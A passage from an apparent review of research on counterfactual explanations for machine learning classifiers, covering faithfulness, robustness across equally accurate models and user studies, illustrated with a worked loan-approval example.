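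Altmeyer and colleagues (2023) used handwritten digits to demonstrate the problem. They trained a simple neural network classifier to more than 90% accuracy, then used three methods to turn a picture of a 9 into one that the classifier labels 7. Wachter and colleagues' method produced a picture almost indistinguishable from the original 9. A method that reduces the classifier's uncertainty produced something like an adversarial example. REVISE produced a much more convincing 7. The classifier was very confident that all three were sevens, so all three counterfactuals are valid. Someone who saw only REVISE's picture might conclude that the classifier had learned what a 7 looks like, but much of the realism came from REVISE's own generative network.

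Altmeyer and colleagues therefore distinguish two properties:

- A counterfactual is *plausible* if it fits the real distribution of inputs in the target class.
- It is *faithful* if it fits the distribution that the classifier has learned for that class.

One way to find out what a classifier has learned is to start from random inputs and repeatedly adjust them to raise the score for the target class, adding a little random noise at each step. A counterfactual's unfaithfulness is its average distance from the resulting inputs, and its implausibility is its average distance from real inputs in the target class. A valid counterfactual can do badly on both measures.

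Their own method, ECCCo, minimises the prediction error plus penalties for distance from the original input, a low score in the target class and uncertainty about the class. It uses no second model of the data. The table gives results for a Californian housing dataset, and lower values are better. The "hybrid" networks were also trained to generate realistic inputs.

| Classifier | Method | Unfaithfulness | Implausibility |
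|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks | Wachter and colleagues | 4.04 | 1.13 |
| | REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 |
| | ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 |
| Hybrid networks | Wachter and colleagues | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| | REVISE | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| | ECCCo | 1.40 | 0.69 |

For the ordinary networks, REVISE's counterfactuals are by far the most plausible, while ECCCo's are the most faithful and the least plausible. For the hybrid networks, the two methods give similar results on both measures. This supports the idea that plausibility and faithfulness conflict mainly when the classifier has learned an unrealistic picture of the class. Some of the differences in faithfulness are small, though. For a simple network on handwritten digits, ECCCo's unfaithfulness was 0.243 and REVISE's was 0.248.

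A weakness in the definition of faithfulness is that it treats a high score as a sign of a typical member of the class. The lender's score keeps rising with income, without a peak, so the adjusted inputs would drift towards the highest income the form allows, with no debt and 50 years in the job. A counterfactual near that record would count as faithful, but it would explain the applicant's rejection no better than the millionaire's record did. Altmeyer and colleagues report that ECCCo sometimes overshoots when they do not restrain the penalty for a low score. They did not apply ECCCo to decision trees, because their measure of unfaithfulness depends on how the score responds to tiny changes in the input. A search that does not need this information could still use ECCCo's penalties.

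### Training the classifier to have plausible counterfactuals

If a faithful explanation is implausible, the fault may lie with the classifier. Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, propose changing the classifier itself. During training, they repeatedly pick an example and another class, and search for a counterfactual in that class. They use the results in two ways:

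1. When the search reaches the other class, the training lowers the classifier's score for the counterfactual and raises it for a real member of that class. This discourages the classifier from favouring unrealistic inputs.
2. Inputs from partway through the search serve as adversarial examples, as long as no feature has changed by more than a small amount. The training teaches the classifier to keep the original class for them.

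The second step defines an adversarial example by the size of the change, not by Freiesleben's test of whether the new class is wrong. This is convenient because a program can measure that size without knowing the true class of the altered input.

The table compares networks trained this way with ordinary ones on four real datasets. The first measure of implausibility is the average distance from the counterfactuals to real members of the target class. The second compares the two groups as a whole. The last column gives the share of searches that found a valid counterfactual.

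| Dataset | Fall in implausibility, by distance | Fall in implausibility, by group | Valid, ordinary → new training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes (Adult) | 0% | 34% | 99% → 68% |
| Californian housing | 11% | 63% | 100% → 100% |
| Credit card defaults | 10% | 50% | 100% → 72% |
| Loan defaults (GMSC) | 11% | 25% | 100% → 94% |

These gains are real but smaller than the paper's headline figure of up to 90%, which comes from an artificial dataset of concentric circles. The lower validity on three of the datasets also matters, because getting no explanation may be worse for someone waiting for one than getting an odd one. Altmeyer and colleagues argue that it isn't a shortcoming, since the training removes easily found but unrealistic answers and a longer search can find more valid ones. The networks became much more resistant to attacks, but on the loan default data they also lost some accuracy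 on unaltered inputs.

The training can also make a classifier rely less on features that people cannot change, such as age. When the training compares a counterfactual with a real member of the target class, it ignores differences in those features, which encourages the classifier to use the others. With age held fixed, the changes needed for a different decision became 44% smaller for the housing data and 66% smaller for the loan defaults, but 18% larger for the credit card defaults. The credit card classifier stopped responding to age, while the loan classifier responded to it more strongly than before.

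Even a classifier whose counterfactuals are faithful and plausible may rely on something senseless. According to one of several theories Freiesleben reviews, adversarial examples exist because they exploit patterns in the training data that predict the class well but that people don't use. The points for pets could reflect such a pattern. If pet owners repaid more often in the old records, an approved applicant with two pets would look realistic, and counterfactual training could leave the 7 points per pet in place. The lender would then have to decide whether pets ought to count.

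## Consistency across models and across similar inputs

Suppose the rejected applicant gets a rise to £44,000 and reapplies the following month. By then the lender has raised the cut-off from 30 to 32. The applicant now scores 30, so the lender rejects the application again. An income of £46,000 would have been enough under either cut-off, but it is further from the original record, at a distance of 1.6 rather than 1.4.

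The nearest counterfactual is fragile because it lies on the decision boundary, so almost any unfavourable change to the rule invalidates it. Even with the same cut-off, if each £1,000 of debt subtracts 2.1 points instead of 2, an income of £44,000 gives a score of only 29.

The advice can also change while the rule stays the same, because the distance depends on the spread of other applicants' records. If new applications raise the scale for debt from 4 to 5.1, a debt of £3,000 is at a distance of 1.37, and an applicant with the same record would get advice about debt instead of income.

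### Measuring consistency

*Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) sorts the research by what changes: the classifier over time, the choice among equally good classifiers, the person's data, or how exactly the person follows the advice. As an example of the last, a rise to £43,900 instead of the advised £44,000 gives a score of 29.9 and another rejection. Each of the other three has a standard measure.

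For a classifier that changes over time, the measure is the invalidation rate, the probability that a retrained classifier puts the counterfactual *x*′ in a different class:

IV(*x*′) = P(*h*′(*x*′) ≠ *h*(*x*′)).

*h* is the classifier being explained, and *h*′ is drawn at random from the classifiers that retraining might produce. If retraining is equally likely to give a cut-off of 28, 29, 30, 31 or 32, an income of 44 fails under two of the five, so its invalidation rate is 40%, while the rate for an income of 46 is zero.

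Many different classifiers can fit the same records about equally well. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity, or the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. The Rashomon set contains every classifier whose loss *L*, the error that training tries to minimise, is within a tolerance ε of the best classifier *h*\*:

*R*(ε) = {*h*′ : *L*(*h*′) ≤ *L*(*h*\*) + ε}.

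A counterfactual is consistent across this set if *h*′(*x*′) is the target class for every *h*′ in *R*(ε).

For small changes to a person's own data, *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) defines the instability of an explanation as

average of *d*(CF(*x*), CF(*x*₂)) over inputs *x*₂ close to *x*,

where CF(*x*) is the counterfactual that the method returns for *x*. This measure concerns whether similar people get similar explanations. Both explanations may be perfectly valid.

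### Retraining a neural network

In *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021) tested how often small random changes in training invalidate counterfactuals. For each of six datasets, they trained a neural network and computed counterfactuals with several methods. They then trained 100 more networks, each with one randomly chosen training record left out, and another 100 on all the records but with different random starting weights. The table gives the invalidation rates for two credit datasets, one of which is HELOC, a set of applications for home-equity credit.

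| Dataset | Search method | One record removed | New random start | Average distance (L2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | L1 | 41% | 56% | 1.33 |
| | L2 | 36% | 56% | 4.49 |
| | Generative network | 20% | 35% | 7.15 |
| | L1, then Stable Neighbor Search | 0% | 7% | 3.40 |
| HELOC | L1 | 30% | 43% | 0.24 |
| | L2 | 55% | 61% | 0.11 |
| | Generative network | 5% | 15% | 1.35 |
| | L1, then Stable Neighbor Search | 0% | 0% | 1.71 |

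Removing a single record from the German credit data invalidated about two in five of the counterfactuals found with L1. The highest invalidation rate in the experiment was 94%, for a dataset about epileptic seizures.

An obvious remedy is to choose a counterfactual further past the boundary, such as the income of £46,000. This works for the lender's formula because it has only one boundary, but a neural network can have many. Suppose a network approves people with a debt of 10 and 2 years in the job if they earn between £44,000 and £50,000, but rejects them again just above that. An income of £49,000 is further from the applicant's than £47,000 is, but it is only £1,000 from the nearest boundary, while £47,000 is £3,000 away. Black and colleagues prove that this can happen even in networks with one hidden layer, and that distance from the original input is a reliable guide only when the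 model is linear.

Greater distance from the input isn't enough to make a counterfactual stable. On German credit, the L2 search found counterfactuals more than three times as far away as those from the L1 search, but retraining the model from new random starts invalidated 56% of each set. (Both searches are approximate, so the L2 search can find counterfactuals that are farther away even when measured by L2.) Across the six datasets, distance accounted for between 1% and 17% of the variation in invalidation rates. The most stable counterfactuals were still farther away than the nearest ones, so some extra distance seems necessary.

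The network's behavior around the counterfactual matters more. The local Lipschitz constant is the maximum rate at which the output changes with the input within a small region. Where this constant is low and the network is confident, retraining should move the nearby boundary less. Black and colleagues prove a bound on one indicator of that movement, but only for retraining of the network's last layer, and the bound doesn't directly limit the invalidation rate.

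Stable Neighbor Search starts from a counterfactual that another method has found and looks for a better one within a fixed radius. Ideally it would maximise the network's confidence minus the local Lipschitz constant, but that takes too much computation, so it maximises the average probability of the target class along a straight line from an all-zeros input to the candidate. Suppose the probabilities at a quarter, half, three quarters and the end of the line are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 for one candidate, and 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9 for another. The network's confidence is the same for both, but the averages are 0.325 and 0.775. The method chooses the second candidate, whose probability levels off instead of jumping at the end of the line.

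On HELOC, the search eliminated invalidation, but the average distance rose about sevenfold, from 0.24 to 1.71. The experiments covered only the mildest kinds of retraining. A bank that changes the network's architecture or trains it on a new year's customers should expect more invalidation.

### Contradictory explanations of one decision

Suppose the lender has a second classifier that fits the past records as well as its formula does. Like the other lender described earlier, this classifier approves everyone with an income of £44,000 or more and ignores debt and time in the job. Both classifiers reject the applicant. An income of £44,000 would have been enough for either to approve the loan, but "With a debt of £3,000 you would have got the loan" is true only of the formula. The explanation the applicant receives therefore depends on which classifier the lender uses, and the lender can't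 choose between them on accuracy.

*Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations* (Hancox-Li, 2020) describes a study by Jiayun Dong and Cynthia Rudin of data on reoffending. Among models of nearly equal accuracy, those that relied more on race relied less on criminal history. A defendant could therefore get different explanations of the same prediction from two models, even though a court would have no statistical reason to prefer either model.

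Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020), in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, call the extra change a person must make after a switch of models the "cost of negative surprise". For the applicant who reached £44,000 before the cut-off rose, it is another £2,000 of income. Using two credit datasets, they tested counterfactuals computed for one model on others of similar accuracy. Counterfactuals from a generative network, which resemble real records, still worked after the switch more often than the nearest counterfactuals in almost every comparison.

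A possible reason appears in one of the datasets, where most of the people the model correctly accepted had paid their loans on time. The generative network's counterfactuals followed this pattern, but one competing method often left a history of late payments unchanged because changing it would have increased the distance. Any sensible credit model is likely to reward paying on time, so advice that includes it should still work if the model changes.

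Sometimes a lender has several models and must choose both a decision and an explanation. A majority vote can reject an applicant even though each model in the majority has a different counterfactual, none of which is valid for the others. Jiang and colleagues describe argumentative ensembling, which looks for a large group of models that agree on the decision and whose counterfactuals are all valid for one another. That group then makes the decision. The group may be a minority of the models, so the result could differ from the majority vote. This seems to put the priorities in the wrong order for a loan, where the decision matters more than whether the explanations are consistent.

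### One counterfactual for a whole set of models

Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, look for the nearest counterfactual that every model in the Rashomon set would accept. Checking the models one by one is impossible, because there are infinitely many. For a linear model, ElliCE approximates the set by an ellipsoid around the best-fitting weights θ. The lowest score that any model in the ellipsoid gives to *x*′ then has an exact formula, and the search requires it to reach the cut-off *t*:

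θᵀ*x*′ − √(2ε *x*′ᵀ*H*⁻¹*x*′) ≥ *t*.

The first term is the ordinary score. The second is a safety margin, where the matrix *H* measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from their best values.

Suppose the lender is unsure only about the weight on income, whose best value is 1, and that ε is 0.01 and *H* is 8. The margin is √(2 × 0.01 / 8) = 0.05 times the income, so the least favourable model gives income a weight of 0.95. The applicant needs 0.95 × income − 20 + 6 to be at least 30, which requires an income of about £46,300. If small changes in the weight worsened the fit more, *H* would be larger and the margin smaller.

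Turbal and colleagues prove four things about the result for linear models when distance is L2:

- It is valid for every model in the ellipsoid.
- No other valid counterfactual is equally near.
- If a person's data change by some distance, the counterfactual moves by no more than that distance.
- A larger ε always puts the counterfactual farther away.

The guarantees cover the ellipsoid, which is identical to the true Rashomon set only in special cases. In a neural network, the method varies the last layer's weights and freezes the rest. Validity still holds for those variations, but the other three guarantees may fail for the person's actual data. One version of ElliCE returns only records from the training data. This keeps its answers realistic but loses the third guarantee, because a tiny change in someone's data can make a different record the nearest.

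Turbal and colleagues tested the method on nine datasets. The table shows the share of counterfactuals for a neural network that stayed valid for every test model, when the test models' loss was at most 10% higher than the original network's. They made the test models by retraining, adding random noise to the weights, or deliberately changing the weights as far as the loss limit allowed.

| Dataset | Method | Retrained | Random noise | Deliberate changes | Distance in last test |
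|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | ElliCE | 100% | 100% | 100% | 5.06 |
| | Delta-robustness | 100% | 100% | 96% | 5.70 |
| | T:Rex | 83% | 1% | 0% | 2.77 |
| Diabetes | ElliCE | 98% | 99% | 98% | 3.22 |
| | T:Rex | 94% | 90% | 94% | 4.18 |
| | ROAR | 86% | 40% | 31% | 1.86 |

Delta-robustness and ROAR guard against limited changes to the model's weights, and T:Rex looks for inputs whose neighbours also get steady, high scores. Surviving retraining is clearly the easiest of the three tests, so a method that passes only that test may still fail on an equally good model of another kind. ElliCE was also fast, taking 1.8 seconds on HELOC, compared with 7 seconds for T:Rex and 242 for Delta-robustness.

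A counterfactual can be consistent across models and still not be sensible advice. In the German credit data, a 44-year-old man had asked to borrow 10,127 marks over 48 months. ElliCE's first counterfactual was a smaller loan over a shorter period, but it also required him to be ten years older and to have 0.29 of an existing credit. When Turbal and colleagues held his age and other features constant, the counterfactual was to borrow 7,073 marks over about 35 months and register a telephone.

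*Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity* (Jabbari, 2026) replaces the ellipsoid with a finite list of models, which can mix linear models, neural networks and decision trees. Its method, ORPM, resembles a game played in rounds. Each round searches within a maximum distance for the best counterfactual against a weighted mixture of the models, then gives more weight to the models that scored that counterfactual lowest.

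Jabbari compared ORPM with ElliCE on 24 linear models and then on 50 more that ORPM had not used. On German credit, with a maximum distance of 5, ORPM's counterfactuals satisfied all 24 models for every person and all 50 new ones for 99% of people. ElliCE's did so for 26% and 27%. On a dataset about loan defaults, both methods' counterfactuals satisfied all 24 models for every person, but ElliCE's satisfied all 50 new ones for 99% of people and ORPM's for none. Protection against a list of known models may therefore give no protection against new ones.

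A shared counterfactual may not exist at all. If one model approved only incomes between £44,000 and £50,000 and another only those above £52,000, no income would satisfy both. More often the shared counterfactual is just too far away. For 24 linear models on German credit and a maximum distance of 2, Jabbari separates three levels of difficulty:

| Requirement | Success |
|---|---|
| A typical single model has a counterfactual within reach | 92.5% |
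| Every model has one, but they may differ | 64.4% |
| One counterfactual works for every model | 57.2% |

Most of the loss comes from a few models that are hard to satisfy. Requiring a single shared counterfactual adds only 7 percentage points to that loss. ORPM found a shared counterfactual for 99.7% of people when the maximum distance was 5.

### Nearly identical people, different advice

Asha and Ben are two rejected applicants who have both been in their jobs for 2 years. Asha earns £24,000 and owes £7,000. Ben earns £23,800 and owes £6,900. Both score 16. Suppose the scale for debt is 5.1 and the lender allows only one feature to change. Asha's nearest counterfactual is to have no debt, which brings her score to 30. Ben would score only 29.8 without his debt, so the lender tells him he needed £14,000 more income. The two applicants are 0.04 apart, but their counterfactuals are 2.73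 apart, nearly 70 times as far.

The jump occurs because the explanation can change only one feature. If it could change two, Ben's explanation would be "no debt and £200 more income", almost the same as Asha's.

Other jumps occur without any such limit. Leofante and Potyka (2023), in *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity*, consider inputs that lie between two boundaries. Suppose a health app labels anyone who sleeps between 6 and 10 hours a night "normal". For someone who sleeps 7.9 hours, the nearest counterfactual is just below 6 hours, and for someone who sleeps 8.1 hours it is just above 10. Two people who differ by 12 minutes get counterfactuals about four hours apart. Similarly, two inputs near the centre of a circle can have their nearest counterfactuals on opposite sides of it. Leofante and Potyka use the circle to show that a method returning only the nearest counterfactual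 cannot keep the gap between explanations in proportion to the gap between inputs. A better search algorithm doesn't help, because the nearest counterfactuals are themselves far apart.

Their remedy is to return every counterfactual whose distance is within a tolerance ε of the smallest. If two people in the same class are less than ε/2 apart, each person's list then includes the other's nearest counterfactual. Moving from one person to the other adds less than ε/2 to the distance from that counterfactual and reduces the smallest distance by less than ε/2, so the counterfactual is still within ε of the smallest. With a tolerance of half an hour, each sleeper would be told about both 6 hours and 10 hours.

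The full list of counterfactuals can be infinite, so in practice the method keeps only those that differ enough from the ones already chosen. In experiments, it gave similar people more similar sets of explanations than DiCE did. This consistency is another reason to offer several counterfactuals, besides giving the person a choice.

Instability can hide unfair treatment. Jiang and colleagues report that researchers have trained neural networks so that people outside a protected group can always find an easier way to a better decision than people in it. Similar explanations do not rule out unfairness either, because two people could receive the same advice when one of them would find it much harder to follow.

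### Should an explanation survive a new model?

The practical argument for consistency is that people act on explanations. Someone who spends a year paying off £7,000 of debt can fairly complain if the lender then says that debt no longer counts. *Agree to Disagree* (2021) argues that consistent explanations create trust, since users don't expect a small update to the model to change them. This is plausible, but none of the studies in Jiang and colleagues' 2024 survey of the field had tested how inconsistency affects people.

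Hancox-Li adds an argument from the philosophy of science. If several partly independent methods reach the same result, it can be wrong only if all of them are wrong. If three independent methods each have a 20% chance of error, the chance that all three fail is 0.8%. An explanation that recurs across many good models is therefore more likely to reflect a real pattern, while one that disappears when the random seed changes looks like an accident. For models trained on the same records, 0.8% is too low, because they share any errors in those records. Hancox-Li leaves open how far such models count as independent.

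The counterargument is that an explanation of a model should change when the model does. After the lender raises the cut-off to 32, the explanation "an income of £44,000" is false, and repeating it for consistency would be a mistake. *Flexible and Robust Counterfactual Explanations with Minimal Satisfiable Perturbations* (2023) discusses whether explanations should stay the same after slight changes or reflect them, and gives the example of research on climate change and sea turtles, where explanations ought to respond to small changes in temperature. Hancox-Li accepts this counterargument for explanations of one particular model, and defends consistency only where people also want to learn about the world.

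I think the reply is right about what an explanation must describe, but it doesn't justify every change. If the lender raises the cut-off because more borrowers are defaulting, the new explanation reflects a new reason. But if the models differ only in the random start of their training, nobody has learned anything about the applicant or lending. The old explanation was still true of the old model, but chance helped decide what the applicant would need for a loan. A more consistent explanation would hide this without correcting it.

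Demanding consistency can also hide the facts that someone needs to contest a decision. Take the model that gives 7 points for each pet, and suppose that most equally accurate models ignore pets. A search for counterfactuals that work under all of them would never return having two pets, although that would have reversed the actual decision. Demanding consistency could hide the role of race in the models of reoffending in the same way. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that robust explanations should help to uncover a model's real reasoning, but a feature that only one model uses is still part of that model's reasoning.

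*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proposes treating the whole set of good models, instead of one model, as the natural object of policy. This suggests that an applicant contesting a decision would do better to ask whether an equally good model would have approved the same application unchanged than to ask which counterfactual all the good models share. If such a model exists, the applicant has grounds for a review.

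When a counterfactual is given as advice, it is worth accepting a somewhat more distant one for the sake of consistency across models, because the applicant will face whatever model is in use when they reapply. The lender could recommend £46,000 while stating that £44,000 would have been enough under the present rule. It could instead promise to honour the explanation by lending to anyone who reaches £44,000 within a year, with the same debt and no less time in the job, even if the model has changed. The lender would then bear the risk of retraining the model, and the applicant would not need the extra £2,000.

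## What experiments with people show

A counterfactual can be valid, sparse, near and plausible by every measure described so far and still not help the person who reads it. Experiments that test whether counterfactuals help people usually measure understanding by how well people predict the model's output or do a task with its help, and trust by questionnaires or by how often people rely on the model. They mostly measure action by recording what people say they would do. Such experiments are scarce. Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, cite a survey of papers on counterfactual explanations in which fewer than a third reported any test with users and about 7% compared one method with another.

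### Predicting the model

Researchers disagree even on whether counterfactuals help people more than no explanation. Greta Warren and colleagues used a simulated app that judged whether someone was over the drink-driving limit. People who had seen its decisions with counterfactuals predicted new decisions better than people who had seen causal explanations or none. Van der Waa and colleagues simulated an app that advises diabetics on insulin and found no such gain. More worryingly for medicine, people in that experiment also followed the app's advice when it was wrong, according to Delaney and colleagues.

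In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) tested explanations that give a range for each feature, because a single counterfactual may give too little information. For the loan, such an explanation might read "with an income of at least £44,000, a debt of at most £10,000 and at least 2 years in the job, you would have got the loan". Their 236 participants estimated house prices with the help of an AI model. Throughout the experiment, each person saw either no explanation, a list of feature weights, a single counterfactual or a set of ranges.

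When the model's estimate was on the screen, people who saw ranges came closer to the true price than people with no explanation. The effect on the error was −0.164 in the units of the statistical analysis. Single counterfactuals had an effect of −0.123, which narrowly missed significance (p = 0.08). The explanation types did not differ significantly from one another, so it goes too far to claim that ranges are clearly better. The task also measures how well people use a prediction more than whether they understand the model. When participants had to predict the model's estimate for a house without seeing it or an explanation, all four groups did about equally well.

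In the last part, participants chose between the model's estimate and their own. The odds of choosing the model were about 54 times as high with ranges as with no explanation (a coefficient of 3.99 in log odds), but the difference disappeared when three of the ten features were hidden. Relying on the model was usually wise here because people made larger errors by themselves. With an app like the one for diabetics, the same extra trust would do harm whenever the app's advice was wrong.

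### Learning from near or realistic counterfactuals

In *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) found that people learned more from the nearest counterfactuals than from realistic ones, contrary to the researchers' expectations. Players of their online game chose how many leaves of each of five plants to feed a pack of aliens, up to six per plant. The pack grew or shrank depending on its diet. Unknown to the players, growth increased with the amount of plant 2, but only if the diet also had one or two leaves of plant 4 or at least four of plant 5.

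After every second round, the game showed players which diets would have given a better result. One group saw the nearest better diets, while the other saw only diets that occurred in the model's training data, which is what "plausible" meant in this experiment. Kuhl and colleagues recruited 100 people and excluded those who rushed, failed attention checks or kept repeating the same answers, which left 40 in the first group and 34 in the second.

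The two groups did not differ significantly in the first ten rounds. The group with the nearest diets had larger packs by 0.69 standard deviations in round 11 and by 1.10 in round 12, the last. Each round multiplied the size of the previous pack, so small advantages had time to build up. Both groups rated the feedback as about equally helpful, with averages of 3.70 and 3.64. The more successful group was no better at identifying which plants mattered. It got 2.85 out of five right, compared with 3.21 for the other group and 2.5 for guessing.

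Kuhl and colleagues suggest that the realism of the plausible diets could not help players who knew nothing about what aliens eat, while those diets were further from what the players had just tried. The loan example shows why this extra distance might hinder learning. Suppose the rejected applicant hears about a real borrower with an income of £45,000, a debt of £8,000 and 4 years in the job. This borrower differs in three ways, so the applicant cannot tell which difference mattered. If the applicant is told instead that an income of £44,000 would have been enough, only income differs, so they know that it mattered.

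The experiment does not establish which kind of counterfactual suits loan applicants, who know a good deal about pay and debt and may dismiss an absurd profile. The researchers also removed some of the training data to make the two kinds of counterfactual differ, so a lender with dense records would see a smaller difference. The model was a regression tree that predicted growth, not a classifier. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that counterfactuals from real records are easier to learn from. In a companion study, *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (2022), players who received no explanations learned so little that the researchers ran a second experiment with a simpler version of the game.

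### How people correct a classifier's mistakes

People who make their own counterfactuals don't stay close to the original. Delaney and colleagues gave 42 computer science students 50 handwritten digits that a neural network had misread, such as a 5 that it took for a 3. The students changed each image with a digital pen and eraser to help the network label it correctly. Half were told to make the smallest possible changes. The researchers averaged the students' versions of each digit and compared these averages with the output of four search methods, including REVISE and the method of Wachter and colleagues.

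The students made significantly larger changes than three of the four methods. The fourth, REVISE, changed the images as much or more, depending on the distance used. Students who had been told to change as little as possible made smaller edits than the others, but these were still larger than the machines'. The network gave the right label an average probability of 0.94 for the students' digits, compared with 0.33 to 0.66 for the four methods'. In a pilot with five more students and 30 misclassified doodles, people corrected a helicopter that had been classified as a mushroom by drawing in the rotor blades, while the search methods that found an answer altered a few scattered pixels.

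Delaney and colleagues conclude that people prefer counterfactuals close to a typical member of the other class. But the students could not see where the network's boundary lay, so they may have drawn an unmistakable 5 because they didn't know how small a change would be enough. They were also asked to help a program, not to explain its mistake to another person. Nobody in the experiment learned from the finished images, so the result does not contradict the alien game, where people learned more from the nearest counterfactuals.

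An earlier experiment by Cai and colleagues did test learning from drawings. In it, 1,150 people drew objects for a program to recognise. When the program failed, showing people other drawings of the intended object improved their understanding of the system, but showing them drawings from other classes, which served as counterfactuals, did not. Both experiments used things that everyone can picture, whereas few patients know what a healthy scan looks like, so most could not fill in the missing parts as the students did.

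### Whether the scenario seems realistic

Psychologists call an explanation coherent if it fits what its recipient already believes. In *Capturing Users' Reality*, Förster, Hühn and colleagues (2021) take this to mean that the scenario must be realistic and differ from the facts in a way suited to explaining them. They built a search method that favours common combinations of features, and applied it to a neural network that sorts German houses into eight price ranges. For one house in the €200,000 to €350,000 range, the method suggested slightly more living space, floor heating, two more parking spaces and a well-kept condition instead of one needing renovation. With these changes, the network put the house in the €600,000 to €800,000 range.

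Forty-six students each rated ten houses from 0 to 3 without knowing where the descriptions came from. Some were counterfactuals from the new method, and some came from an adapted version of Wachter and colleagues' method. The rest were real houses or random mixtures of values.

| Source of the description | Realistic | Typical |
|---|---|---|
| New method | 1.78 | 1.32 |
| Adapted from Wachter and colleagues | 1.50 | 1.12 |
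| Real houses | 1.70 | 1.44 |
| Random mixtures | 1.06 | 0.82 |

The new method's houses seemed about as realistic as real ones. Its advantage over the older method was significant but modest, with effect sizes of 0.59 for realism and 0.57 for typicality. These appear to be the chance that a rating from one group is higher than a rating from the other, so 0.5 would mean no difference.

The students then saw pairs of houses and judged whether the differences explained the gap in price. Förster and colleagues found that the new method's counterfactuals got the higher average rating in 63% of comparisons, even though the students considered them less sparse. These counterfactuals changed a median of six features, compared with three for the older method. The evidence here is weak (p < 0.1), but it suggests that people will accept extra changes if the result looks like a real house. The students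 only gave ratings, so the experiment doesn't show whether they understood the network any better.

### Willingness to act

For a rejected applicant, the practical test of an explanation is whether they would act on it. In *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*, Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024) recruited 362 working people in Japan who were interested in a car loan and had no existing loans. The participants imagined applying for a loan worth a third of their yearly income and submitted 16 facts about themselves. About two weeks later, they received a rejection and five suggested profiles. They rated on a seven-point scale whether each profile was a reasonable explanation for the rejection and whether they would act on it.

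Across 1,738 ratings, the number and total size of the changes in an explanation had no significant connection with how reasonable people found it, but both were significantly connected with their willingness to act on it (p < 0.001 for both). Willingness was highest for the smallest changes, fell as the changes grew, and then levelled off. One participant would change their working hours "in a heartbeat", while another refused to change "various things just to apply for a loan".

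The experiment behind the acceptance result had a design flaw. The imaginary lender rejected any loan above a quarter of the applicant's income, but income was not among the 16 facts. Each suggestion came from the profile of someone who earned a third more, so the listed changes would not by themselves have reversed the decision. One participant, told to work from home for two to four hours a day instead of under two, was justifiably sceptical, writing "Almost same" and rejecting the explanation. People might find a small change more convincing if it decided the case, as an income of £44,000 does for the lender in the loan example.

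The result about action is less exposed to this problem, though Tominaga and colleagues measured stated intentions and nobody had to follow the advice. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot with consistent results, in which 20 people imagined being refused credit and chose between two ways of reversing each refusal. They preferred the nearer option in about 63% of cases and the sparser one in about 69%, where chance would give 50%. Nearness and sparsity therefore affect people's choices, but they leave many of those choices unexplained.

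Part of the reason is that people disagree about which changes are hard. In the main experiment, 41 people took part in two interviews of about an hour each. Choudhury and colleagues used 25 choices from the first interview to estimate how difficult each person found a change in income, credit score, employment, education or loan amount. They then computed a distance with those personal weights. In the second interview, participants chose the option that was nearer by their own weights over the one that was nearer by the ordinary distance 80.2% of the time. (Rounding made no difference: people chose exact and rounded figures about equally often.)

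Personal weights can change the advice in the loan example too. If the applicant finds each unit of change in income twice as hard as one in debt, the distance to an income of 44 doubles from 1.4 to 2.8, and a debt of 3 becomes the closer option at 1.75. Many people also had firm limits. One said that raising their income by more than 20% would require a new job. For the loan applicant, that limit would be £36,000, which rules out the usual explanation of an income of 44.

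Choudhury and colleagues combined limits and weights into a rule that predicted 27 of 32 choices, but they had devised the rule from the same interviews. The participants, many of them recruited through university mailing lists, only imagined being refused. The experiment is stronger evidence that effort differs between people than for any particular set of weights.

### What people like and what helps them

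The easiest test is to ask people which explanations satisfy them. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025) analysed ratings of 30 short scenarios by 196 people, after excluding ten others. In one scenario, a woman with a high-school education was told that she would need a bachelor's degree to earn above the average. Participants rated their overall satisfaction with each explanation and seven of its qualities. The seven quality ratings together accounted for about 76% of the variation in satisfaction.

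Feasibility and trust, meaning belief that the change would bring the promised result, were most strongly associated with satisfaction. One extra point out of six for either quality went with 0.36 more points of satisfaction when the other ratings stayed the same. The figure was 0.17 for completeness and 0.07 for consistency, which Domnich and colleagues also call coherence. When they left feasibility and trust out of the analysis, the figure for consistency rose to 0.32. People who find a scenario inconsistent also tend to find it infeasible and hard to believe, so the low figure doesn't show that consistency is unimportant. Because each person gave all the ratings, a general good or bad impression could also have raised or lowered them together.

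Domnich and colleagues found a weak link between complexity and satisfaction, and infer that extra detail need not put people off. But their data are weaker evidence about sparsity than they seem. The complexity scale ran from −2 (too simple) to 2 (too complex), with the ideal at 0, and the most satisfying explanations clustered near the middle. A linear analysis will miss a peak there, however high it is. They also cite research in which people preferred explanations of everyday events that named several causes, and a survey in which doctors preferred explanations with the most causes. In their own data, people with a medical background rated explanations differently from others, so doctors' and patients' preferences may differ.

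Satisfaction and understanding don't always increase together. Domnich and colleagues report that in the diabetes experiment, counterfactuals raised people's satisfaction and trust without improving their predictions. Wang and Yin found that counterfactuals improved people's understanding of a model's decisions but did not reliably raise their trust in it.

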